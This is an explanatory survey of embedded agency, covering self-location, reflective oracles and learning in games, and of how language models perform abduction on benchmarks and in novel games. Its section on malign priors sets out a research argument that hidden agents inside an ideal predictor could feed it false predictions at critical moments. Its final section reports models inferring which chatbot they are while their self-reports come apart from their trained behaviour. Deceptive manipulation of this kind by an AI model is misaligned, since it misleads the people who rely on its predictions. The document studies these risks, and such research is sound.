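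A bridge also has to specify which part of the world the agent is. Suppose a company has put identical robots in four gardens, and none of the robots has a record of last evening. One robot receives a complete and correct description of all four gardens. Three of the robots left a hose on, and a pipe burst in the fourth garden, so all four lawns are wet. The robot still doesn't know which garden it is in, so it doesn't know why its own lawn is wet. If it considers each garden equally likely, the probability that it left its hose on is 75 percent. It could find out by reading the number on its gate, even though the description already included every gate.

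This changes Hobbs's claim that an agent understands its situation by finding an explanation for what it perceives. The robot has to find a state of affairs that accounts for the wet lawn and also locate itself in it. His requirement of a single coherent situation still applies, but it is stricter because the situation now has to include the observer and the process that produced its readings.

Soares announced the report on the forum LessWrong in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), where a commenter asked why an agent couldn't learn about its own place in the world from ordinary observations. A computer might have sensors that detect the heat from its own hardware, for example. An agent could learn some things this way. A robot could notice that its temperature rises after long calculations, and calculate less on hot days. But in AIXI's hypotheses only actions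 can affect the world, and a calculation is not an action. Some facts also never arrive as observations. A computer that melts receives no further readings, so it can't learn from its own experience that overheating is fatal. A computer could learn this from what happens to other computers, but only if it knew that it was a computer too.

Demski and Garrabrant are unsure that separate bridges are the right structure. Each hypothesis describes the world from no particular point of view, and the agent must then locate itself in that world, which is not how they imagine babies learn.

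Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, tries to do without a separate bridge. The agent's hypotheses cover both the physical universe and the results of computations, and the theory defines which computations a given universe is running. The agent looks for itself wherever the universe runs the agent's program. This suits an agent that knows its program better than its location, although the four robots would still have to work out which garden they were in. In the original version, the agent can also never prefer that fewer computations run, an odd restriction that prevents it from counting the running of any computation as bad in itself.

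### Predicting its own actions

An agent that includes itself in its world model can predict its own actions, and these predictions can interfere with its choices. If the robot is certain that it will leave the garden cushions out, the probability that it brings them in is 0. To work out what would happen if it brought them in, it has to divide by that probability, and 0/0 is undefined.

Reasoning by logical proof can fail in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that one choice leads to more money than the other. If it finds a proof that favours the $5, such as a proof of "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

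1. If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5.
2. It would then be false that it takes the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The whole sentence would therefore be true.
3. So the agent can prove that if the sentence has a proof, the sentence is true.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence itself.

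With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no error.

#### One distribution for actions and observations

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to put AIXI into its own world model. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's universal distribution to predict a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. Every possible history has a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero. It then plans as if these predictions described its environment.

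In this model the agent's own actions are evidence about the world. After a history h and a new action a, the weight of hypothesis i is

w<sub>i</sub>(h, a) = w<sub>i</sub> × ν<sub>i</sub>(h, a) / ξ(h, a),

where w<sub>i</sub> is its prior, ν<sub>i</sub>(h, a) is the probability it gives to the whole sequence, including the action, and ξ(h, a) is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the priors. Suppose the robot considers two worlds equally likely. In one, a careful manufacturer built a robot that turns the hose off 90 percent of the time and a tap that never drips. In the other, a careless one built a robot that turns it off 30 percent of the time and a tap that always drips. If the robot turns the hose off, the probability of the careful manufacturer rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. AIXI would leave it at 50 percent.

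Using one's own behaviour as evidence seems reasonable for explaining the past, but is more controversial for choosing actions. The robot might turn the hose off because doing so would be evidence that the tap isn't dripping, even though it wouldn't stop a drip. Choosing actions by what they would indicate is called evidential decision theory, and choosing them only by what they would cause is called causal decision theory.

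Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so its actions come from a process that none of its hypotheses describes. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the action before it. They adapt an earlier result on predicting selected bits to prove that, for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct observations shrinks towards zero. AIXI's own model does not have this problem, because one of its hypotheses is that observations copy actions, and that hypothesis keeps a fixed share of the weight whatever the actions are.

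The failure occurs because some programs in the universal distribution stop or run forever without printing the next symbol, so the probabilities of the possible symbols can add up to less than 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, dividing each by their total of 0.8 corrects them to 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction, the model eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even when an adversary picks the actions. In the copying example, the uncorrected model therefore fails because it keeps assigning probability to there being no next observation, rather than because it assigns high probability to the wrong one.

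Wyeth and Hutter think the correction probably doesn't work in environments with an element of chance, but the question is still open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that confuse its uncorrected model. The result therefore shows that a general method for explaining everything together, including oneself, isn't guaranteed to learn even a trivial rule, but not that such an agent would fail in practice.

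This shows a risk in Hobbs's demand for coherence. An outside agent can learn how the hose works without explaining why it turned the hose on. A joint explanation has to account for both, so difficulty explaining the agent's behaviour can lead to mistakes about the hose. His claim about plans is also hard to apply to the agent's own future, because the robot can't predict tonight's action from its plan until it has made one, and by then the prediction can't help it choose.

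### Agents that model each other

The neighbour who waters the lawn also forms beliefs about the robot. To explain what he does, the robot may need to work out what he expects the robot to do, which depends on what he thinks the robot expects of him. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other perfectly, no pair of fixed choices would be consistent with both predictions, because whichever player was going to lose would foresee it and switch.

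Game theory resolves this with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Here, both players choose at random with equal probability. But this solution requires agents that already know what the world is like, whereas the aim is an agent that finds this out for itself.

#### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents if its prior gives some positive probability to what they actually do. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth" in 1993. It is realizability applied to games, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is much harder to obtain. Assuming realizability in a game may be contradictory, not just unrealistic as it may be in ordinary learning.

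*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose player 1 considers a set of strategies that player 2 might use, and player 2 does the same for player 1. Each then works out the best response to its beliefs. Player 1's best response may not be in the set that player 2 considers. If player 2 adds it, player 2's beliefs change and so does its best response, which may now be missing from player 1's set. Adding that changes player 1's best response in turn. The solution has to be a set of strategies that already contains the best responses of players who expect each other to use strategies from it.

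#### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?" The program may consult the same oracle.

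A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always giving the same answer would make the oracle wrong, so it avoids the paradox by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold the definition allows either answer. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that an oracle exists whose answers are consistent for all programs at once.

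Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. An earlier version from 2016 had dealt with players who don't know the game, but according to the new paper it didn't fully prove a solution to the original problem. The proof has three main steps:

1. Take all the strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. These include every computable strategy.
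2. Construct a mixture that gives every one of these strategies some weight, and show that the mixture is in the set too.
3. Show that the best response to opponents who follow this mixture is also in the set.

Players who start with these beliefs learn to predict one another in any computable repeated game that they know, and eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care mainly about the next round, they end up choosing heads about half the time without being told to randomise. The oracle can make the two choices equal in value, so either is a best response.

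This is compatible with two earlier results that seemed to rule it out. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can satisfy four reasonable-looking conditions at once. The oracle's set doesn't meet one of them, which requires every random strategy to have a fixed counterpart that always picks actions the random one is reasonably likely to pick. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding a small random amount to each payoff makes learning fail, because exact ties then almost never occur. Wyeth and colleagues don't allow arbitrary payoffs of this kind.

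For players who don't know what game they are in, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. These agents also approach an equilibrium, even if they don't know at first that other players exist.

Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce successive guesses that approach the right answers but can never determine how close they are. The main difficulty is that all the players must share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

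#### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues go further by including the agent's own behaviour in its hypotheses. They define a "universe" as a probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and observations. An embedded Bayesian agent has a prior over universes and updates it on its own actions as well as its observations. The resulting mixture gives the agent a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts what will follow that action.

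Their central theorem is that if the mixture contains a grain of truth about the real universe, including the agent itself, its predictions of both the agent and the environment converge to the right probabilities. To meet this condition, they construct a "reflective universal inductor" and prove that one exists. It is a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions, with a limit on how often they can do so. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't reassign the missing probability of programs that never print anything, but all agents must share one prior and can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

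An agent with beliefs about whole universes can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two robots play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Let s be the probability that the other robot makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3s on average, and not cooperating is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better whenever s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. For exact copies s is 1, so Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate. A causal decision theorist would object that one robot's choice doesn't affect the other's, and that each gets more by not cooperating whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an embedded agent's decision is part of how the universe unfolds, so the agent should not treat it as an intervention from outside.

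A preference for short programs favours explanations that link an agent's policy to its environment. If each robot's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated robots takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same robot takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent.

But accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never does and never finds out that the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that beliefs of this kind can keep an agent on any fixed course of action. They also prove that an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never learn to act well by its own standards, even with a grain of truth. Thompson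 sampling can overcome this by making the agent try other actions, but some of them might disable it.

This problem weakens Hobbs's claim about other agents' plans less than his other two claims. Each agent explains the others by their goals and their beliefs about it, and the infinite regress of "he thinks that I think" has a consistent solution. But plans don't explain every action. If the neighbour has decided to toss a coin, his plan explains why he tossed it but not why he showed heads.

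The claim that explaining is understanding has weaker support, because an agent with dogmatic beliefs can predict everything it will ever see and still be wrong about the results of every action it didn't take. The proofs also assume agents with unlimited computing power. They show how an agent can be made of the same stuff as the world it explains, but not how it can explain a world larger than itself.

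### Hypotheses that contain other agents

An agent with very rich hypotheses may have another problem. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search through any space rich enough to contain agents may turn some up, and that these may have reasons to look helpful while pursuing goals of their own. Solomonoff induction searches all programs, and some short programs describe entire worlds. In 2016 Christiano argued that the inhabitants of such worlds could gain control of its predictions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

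1. Some worlds with simple laws produce intelligent beings if they run for long enough.
2. Some of these beings realise that reasoners in other worlds rely on the universal prior for important decisions, and want to influence them.
3. A program that predicts observations by simulating a world also needs a rule for reading a string of bits from it, such as the state of one cell over time. The beings can guess which rules are simple and control what appears there.
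4. They arrange for the string to match some reasoner's observations, until a false prediction would serve their purpose.
5. Programs of this kind have at least as much weight as the true explanation.

The last premise is the most surprising. The true program also has to describe a world and then pick out the robot's sensor in it, which may take many bits. The beings can choose a place that is easy to describe and aim their predictions at the reasoners that matter most to them. The argument therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify a bridge from the world to the agent's inputs. Kosoy discusses bridge rules and "malign priors" in episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022).

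Suppose the true program has 500 bits and the manipulators' program has 480. The manipulators' program starts with about a million times the weight, and it keeps this advantage as long as both programs make the same predictions. If it then gives 99 percent probability to something false, while the true program is certain of the truth, its advantage falls by a factor of 100, so three such errors erase it. This agrees with Solomonoff's theorem, which limits the total error, but three errors at the worst possible moments could do great harm.

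Each premise is open to question. Nobody can calculate the lengths of the two programs, and the comparison depends on the programming language. The beings would have to guess what distant reasoners observe and want without contacting them, and groups with opposite aims might cancel each other out. They would also need a lot of computation to imitate another world's observations, so a prior that penalises running time as well as length would count against them. But a strong enough penalty could also count against the true laws, if those take a lot of computation to simulate.

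*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably safe in this respect. Every step of computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so a long simulation would need an equally long description and would lose the advantage of having a short one.

The argument matters more as an objection to an ideal than as a concern for a household robot that considers only rain, a sprinkler, a neighbour and itself. If Christiano is right, the hypothesis that ranks best by simplicity and fit could be a trap, and the agent's observations so far would not reveal it. Hobbs's claim that understanding means finding an explanation would then fail for the most powerful explainer anyone has defined. Checking for coherence would not help, because the manipulators' story would be perfectly coherent. Hobbs's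 claim about plans would apply too widely, since on this hypothesis even a wet lawn is a step in somebody's plan.

### Small models of a large world

None of these constructions specifies what a small agent should leave out of its world model. A garden ten metres square contains a million patches of one square centimetre. If each is either wet or dry, the garden has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states. A robot that records only whether each of four flower beds is wet needs to distinguish 16 states. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) describes this approach, called abstraction, as throwing away information while still being able to predict some aspects of the system reliably. For example, a few summary figures for a gas, such as the number of its particles and their average energy, are enough to predict its pressure without tracking individual particles.

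The essay claims that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction, but it offers intuitions rather than a proof. A theory of abstraction would have to determine which questions a given model can answer, and which parts of the world can be represented by a much smaller model. The robot can use the four-bed model to work out which beds to water, but not to find out that a drip has made a puddle under the tap.

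One reason to doubt that a small model can be good enough is the Conant–Ashby theorem, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* concludes from it that an agent whose model doesn't match the world exactly will act suboptimally. That conclusion seems too strong. The robot loses nothing by treating two states of the garden as one if both call for the same watering, though it does lose something when the difference matters and its model can't express it.

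An agent may therefore need several models and a way to move between them. Demski and Garrabrant note that models at different levels can contradict each other. The contradiction may be harmless because the simpler model is only an approximation, or it may show that one of the models is wrong. A better model may also lack concepts for the things the agent cares about. A robot whose goal is a healthy lawn might learn to describe the garden entirely as molecules, and would then need to work out which arrangements of molecules count as a lawn.

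Hobbs's requirement that an agent explain all its observables is unworkable in this setting, even as an ideal for an agent of fixed size. The agent can at most explain the features its models keep. Coherence then means that the models agree where they overlap. If the water meter shows heavy use overnight and the four-bed model attributes the wet lawn to rain, the robot has two acceptable explanations that don't fit together.

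Abstraction also lets the robot include itself in its model. A complete map of the garden that included the map itself would have to include a map of the map, and so on without end. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* suggests that a model could instead contain a pointer to itself, much as a program can refer to its own code. For everyday purposes, the robot can use an even simpler model of itself, such as "I tend to forget the hose when my battery is low", which was enough to explain the wet lawn. To plan, however, the robot must also know which events in its model are its own decisions, so that it can work out what would happen if it decided differently.

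A model that others can see may change what it describes. If a traffic map sends every driver down the same empty road, the road fills up and the map is wrong. The map's makers could send drivers down different roads at random, the same remedy that reflective oracles use. A commenter on the essay doubts that this randomness is the same kind of thing as ordinary uncertainty. A driver may not know whether a road is clear, either because nobody has looked or because the answer depends on what the map predicts. In reply, the essay's author expects one account of probability to cover both cases, but says the right interpretation is still missing.

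## How language models explain observations and infer their own situation

Hobbs's and Gordon's programs could explain a wet lawn only with rules that somebody had written for them. A language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If someone asks it why a lawn might be wet, it can suggest rain, a sprinkler, a burst pipe and other causes without being given such rules. It therefore seems to have a source of new hypotheses, which the older programs lacked. Suggesting hypotheses does not show that it chooses well among them, and some philosophers deny that it is doing abduction at all.

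### Choosing an explanation and producing one

In *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), Salimi, Parnian and colleagues review more than 60 papers on abduction in language models. They sort the tests into those where a model generates a hypothesis and those where it selects one from a list. They also tested 11 models, using one fixed instruction for each task. The newest was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

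| What the model has to select | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence that best links two events | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| The likelier cause of an everyday event | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| The solution to a detective story | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| The culprit in a second set of murder mysteries | 60.8% | 92.1% |

GPT-5.4 does almost as well as people on the short questions. It falls furthest behind them on the second set of murder mysteries, where the clues are scattered through a long text and a single explanation has to fit them all. GPT-4o, an older model, did better on that set, with 68.0 percent. On the detective stories, the average person does little better than GPT-5.4, but the best human solvers get more than 80 percent right.

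A medical test most clearly shows the difference between selecting and generating. When GPT-5.4 received a list of possible diseases, it ranked the right one among its top three in 98.7 percent of cases. When it had to name three diseases without a list, the right one was among them in 63.0 percent. In the other 37 percent, even a perfect choice among its own candidates would have been wrong, which is the problem van Fraassen described. Some of the drop may come from the marking, which required a strict match between disease names.

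The results for generation vary widely. In two tests that required supplying a fact missing from a set of logical rules, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 percent on one and 21.5 percent on the other. Salimi and colleagues suspect that the harder test often has several reasonable answers and that the marking accepts only some of them. The ranking of models also depends on how quality is measured. When models wrote sentences linking two events, GPT-4o's sentences most resembled the human-written ones, but GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest win rate, 71.3 percent, in direct comparisons with those human sentences.

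Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies. The median accuracy was about 80 percent for deduction, 43 percent for abduction and 29 percent for induction. Models that did well at deduction did not always do well at abduction. The studies used different questions for each kind of reasoning, so these figures don't show that abduction is harder in itself.

### When there is nothing to explain

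*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares abduction and deduction more closely, using 216 problems of each kind built from the same sentences. An abduction problem about a garden might give the rule "All lawns that got rain are wet" and the observation "These lawns are wet". The model then chooses between "These lawns got rain", "These lawns did not get rain" and "Neither is a good explanation". The first answer is correct.

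In half of the abduction problems, neither hypothesis explains the observation. Suppose the rule is "All wet lawns are slippery" and the observation is again that the lawns are wet. The rule implies that the lawns are slippery, but this doesn't explain why they are wet. GPT-4 solved more than 80 percent of the problems that had an explanation and none of the 108 that didn't. Overall, it solved 42 percent of the abduction problems and 72 percent of the deduction problems. It was also less accurate when a rule contradicted common sense (35 percent) than when the rule was believable (47 percent).

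In a 2026 paper by Abe and colleagues, eight worked examples raised GPT-4's score on deduction to 96 percent but lowered its score on abduction to 29 percent. The same examples raised Llama 3 70B's score on abduction from 37 to 75 percent. The models are much older than the paper, and Abe and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room to work out the problem in writing. The results are best read as a record of a failure in early models, which tended to offer an explanation whether or not there was one.

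### The argument that language models only appear to explain

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, have a name for this tendency, "over-abduction". They argue that it is a symptom of something deeper, and that a language model does not perform abduction even when its explanation is right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token.
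2. Nothing in this process tests a hypothesis or checks it against the world, and the model has no concept of truth.
3. Inferring the best explanation requires weighing hypotheses by how well they account for the facts.
4. People wrote the training text, and much of it records explanations that they reached by abduction. A model that imitates this text will reproduce the form of those explanations.
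5. The model's answers therefore look like the results of abduction, although the process that produced them is something else.

In one example invented by Floridi and colleagues, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick oil, then says that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely cause. They interpret this last statement as a conversational habit the model picked up from human writers. The user had described almost nothing, so the model had little to weigh.

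One objection they consider is that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They reply that a student who has seen many worked solutions can also solve a new problem in the same format, and that models often fail when the format changes slightly. Another objection is that newer models reason at length before answering. They reply that the model produces the tokens of this hidden reasoning in the same way as all its other tokens.

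The first premise is true, but it is mostly about how a model delivers its output rather than how it computes it. Gordon's program could print its best explanation one word at a time and would still have found it by comparing the alternatives. A lack of contact with the world doesn't settle the matter either. Hobbs's program had no sensory access to Boston or to an office, and its symbols had no meaning for it. If it still performed abduction, then knowing the world only through text doesn't by itself prevent a language model from doing so.

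The remaining claim, that the model doesn't weigh hypotheses, is about what happens inside the network. High scores can't refute it because they measure only the final answer. Salimi and colleagues make the same point about the tests in their survey, and add that researchers still know little about how models represent or compare competing hypotheses.

The argument does, however, predict that a model limited to reproducing familiar explanations will do badly in a world whose rules appear in no text. Floridi and colleagues likewise write that "the facade can crack" in truly novel situations.

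### Proposing rules and testing them

A computer game can serve as such a world if the model doesn't know the rules. In Baba Is You, the rules are made of words that the player can push around the map. While the words WALL, IS and STOP are lined up, walls block the player. If the player pushes one of the words out of line, walls no longer block anything.

Sabaté, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Boldly Propose, Carefully Verify*, built an agent that starts without knowing what any such rule does. It works in a cycle:

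1. A planning program uses the agent's current beliefs to predict what each move will do, and looks for a way to win.
2. When a move has an unexpected result, the agent gives a language model the prediction, the actual result, the words now in force and its current beliefs.
3. The model proposes what one of the rules means. If the character failed to enter a wall, it might propose that things with the property STOP can't be walked through.
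4. The model then suggests experiments, such as trying another wall or breaking up the sentence and trying the first wall again.

This is Peirce's sequence of surprise, hypothesis, prediction and test. GLM-4.5-Air, a fairly small open model, generated the hypotheses, and Gemini 3 Pro turned them into code for the planner. The agent went through the first six levels, which introduce eight properties. Three of its hypotheses were wrong. It corrected two immediately but kept the third, about PUSH, for longer because it was good enough to solve many levels. The planner could not handle the last two levels, so a person planned the moves there, using only what the agent believed.

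GLM-4.5-Air's training data might have included text about Baba Is You. To test whether the model was relying on memorized information about the game, Sabaté and colleagues changed the words in five surprising moves. "WALL IS STOP" became "BARRIER IS IMMOVABLE" in one version and "PENTAGON IS RED" in another. The model proposed a rule 25 times for each version of each move, and three experts rated the proposals. Synonyms made little difference, which suggests that it wasn't relying on memory. Unrelated words made its hypotheses clearly worse, though some were still correct. The model was therefore using the usual meanings of the words as well as its observations, as people who play the game do.

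Sabaté and colleagues cite Floridi and colleagues with approval, yet conclude that abduction is the only job a language model should have in an agent. The two groups disagree mainly over the word "abduction". Both would let the model suggest explanations and have something more reliable check them.

In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), the model does the checking and planning as well. The agent uses Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and at first knows only which actions it can take. At the end of each game, it learns whether it won or lost. After every five games, it rereads what happened and rewrites two lists in plain English, one of the game's rules and one of advice on strategy. It consults both lists when it next predicts the result of a move.

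| Game | Untrained model that knows the true rules | Agent that has to find the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper (25 cells, 3 mines) | 26% | 54% |
| Frozen Lake (reach the goal without falling into a hole) | 79% | 97% |

The agent also won 84 percent of its games of Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a marked place. When Wang and colleagues removed the list of rules, its success at Minesweeper stayed low. When the agent wrote the rules once and never revised them, it improved briefly and then got worse, so having an explanation and revising it both mattered.

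These figures overstate what the written rules achieved, because the researchers also trained the model's network on its wins and losses. A second experiment partly separates the two effects. The researchers took a model trained on Frozen Lake, stopped training its network, and let it play Minesweeper, where it could improve only by rewriting its documents. It reached 47 percent. But Minesweeper is a famous game, so the model may have recognised it instead of discovering its rules.

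The agent's rules were also partly wrong. The agent described a Minesweeper win as leaving no covered cells, but the cells with mines have to stay covered. It could still win because it reasoned correctly about individual moves, so its success doesn't prove that its stated explanation was correct.

### Games that nobody has described

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark introduced by Chollet (2026), makes it much harder to rely on memory. It consists of 135 hand-made games that use no language and avoid cultural knowledge. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs, so trying everything at random gives a low score.

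In March 2026, the best models scored below 1 percent. By the end of July the record was about 30 percent, and GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its written notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports the figure for the next model to hold the record.

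#### How the earlier models failed

The low scores are informative because ARC Prize also studied how the models went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its researchers reviewed 160 game recordings and the models' written reasoning. They used AI tools for a first analysis and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to fit it into an account of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by the sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint from it. It never concluded that it should turn the container and then pour to copy the pattern in the corner. It explained separate observations correctly but didn't combine them into the single coherent explanation that Hobbs asks for.

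Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. Floridi and colleagues' account predicts this kind of error.

The third problem was learning the wrong lesson from a success. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake happened not to matter on that level, but the second level required the player to push things and match shapes, and the model never recovered. Winning had given it more confidence in a false hypothesis, as in Yang and Zhu's example of a learner whose hypotheses don't include the true one.

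In the survey's terms, Opus 4.7 selected a hypothesis before it had generated enough of them, and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more hypotheses but was better at generating them than at selecting one. It sometimes named the right hypothesis, then went on to others without making a plan from it.

#### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that writes compact theories of each game. The model invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the order of its planned actions. One note records the turn and the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Like the theories that the Apperception Engine searched for, the notes describe objects, states and rules, but nobody gave the model a template for them.

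When GPT-6 Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for the guards' patrols. Another program compared the model's predictions with its observations. With this program, the model supplied its own version of the check that Floridi and colleagues say language models lack by default.

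The gap between the model's two scores shows how much its performance depends on memory. In the standard set-up, it retains only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses the record when it becomes too long. In this second set-up, with the highest reasoning effort, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It could evidently find the rules of nearly every game, but with notes alone it often couldn't retain what it had worked out.

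Other developers enforce the check from outside the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, an agent that records every frame of a game. A proposed rule has to reproduce those frames before the agent can act again. Retrodict scored 99.9 percent on the benchmark's public games and cost $654. Hobbs's demand to explain the complete set of observables is practical in a game whose whole history fits in a log, though it seemed hopeless for a robot with a camera.

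These results are evidence against the prediction that models will fail where no text describes the rules. They don't refute Floridi and colleagues' conclusion, because one can still call the process statistical imitation, and their paper leaves open what future systems may do. But an agent that forms a hypothesis about a new game, derives a prediction, tests it and revises the hypothesis is doing everything Peirce asked of an inquirer. Anyone who denies that this is abduction would have to name a requirement beyond behaviour and say whether Hobbs's programs meet it.

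The success also has limits, since ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one clear counterexample is enough to reject a rule. In a garden, rain sometimes fails to wet the lawn, so a robot would be wrong to reject the rule that rain wets the lawn because of one exception. The games also signal when the player has completed a level, but nobody tells the robot when it has understood why the lawn was wet.

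### Working out which chatbot it is

In all these tests, the thing to explain lies outside the model. A language model can also have evidence about itself, such as its own earlier answers in a conversation. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can use such evidence to infer what it is. They invented three chatbots:

- Pangolin answers in German, whatever the language of the question.
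- Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", and always chooses the wrong one.
- Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot. The descriptions might include the fact that Pangolin answers in German, but they contained no sample responses from any of the chatbots.

In the first experiment, each conversation began with a few questions and answers in the style of one chatbot, as if the model had given those answers itself. The researchers then asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. To answer "Pangolin", the model had to recognise that the earlier answers were in German and connect this with a description from its training. The researchers call this inference "out of context" because the description appeared nowhere in the conversation. Simple imitation is an unlikely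 explanation, since the model had no examples to imitate that paired the name with the behaviour.

After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time and gave the next most common name less than 1 percent of the time. But it called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time even when it had seen no answers, so only the increase above 49 percent is evidence that it drew a conclusion from the German.

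GPT-4o did worse on the other two chatbots. It rarely identified Albatross, and it called itself Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's answers than before. GPT-4o mini didn't show the effect for any of the three. Both models described the behaviour correctly more often than they gave the right name. The experiment therefore shows that one of these models, both now well behind the best, could make this kind of inference for one chatbot. It doesn't show how common such inference is.

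#### When the name and the behaviour come apart

In the second experiment, the evidence came from training instead of the conversation. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o over seven rounds to behave more and more like Axolotl. In the first round, 30 to 40 percent of the words in the example answers began with a vowel, and in the last, more than 90 percent did. They compared a model that had read the descriptions of the chatbots with one that hadn't.

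The model that had read them learned faster. After four rounds, half of its words began with a vowel, while the other model took seven rounds to reach that level. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this peaked after the second round and then declined, apart from one later spike. After the sixth round, the model called itself Axolotl less often than it had before training, even though it was behaving more like Axolotl than ever.

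Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten the descriptions as it learned new material. Whatever the reason, the model's statements about itself were a poor guide to how it had changed. A researcher who asked only for its name after the last round would have concluded that the descriptions had no effect.

They propose two ways the model might get from German answers to the name. It might first infer the description "answers in German" and then recall which chatbot fits it. Or training might have linked the name and the description so closely that anything resembling the description brings up the name. These possibilities correspond to the two sides of the dispute over Floridi and colleagues' argument, but here, unusually, a test could tell them apart. Only a model that takes separate steps should be able to answer questions such as which chatbot would not have given these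 answers, or whether it is named after an amphibian. The experiment didn't include such questions.

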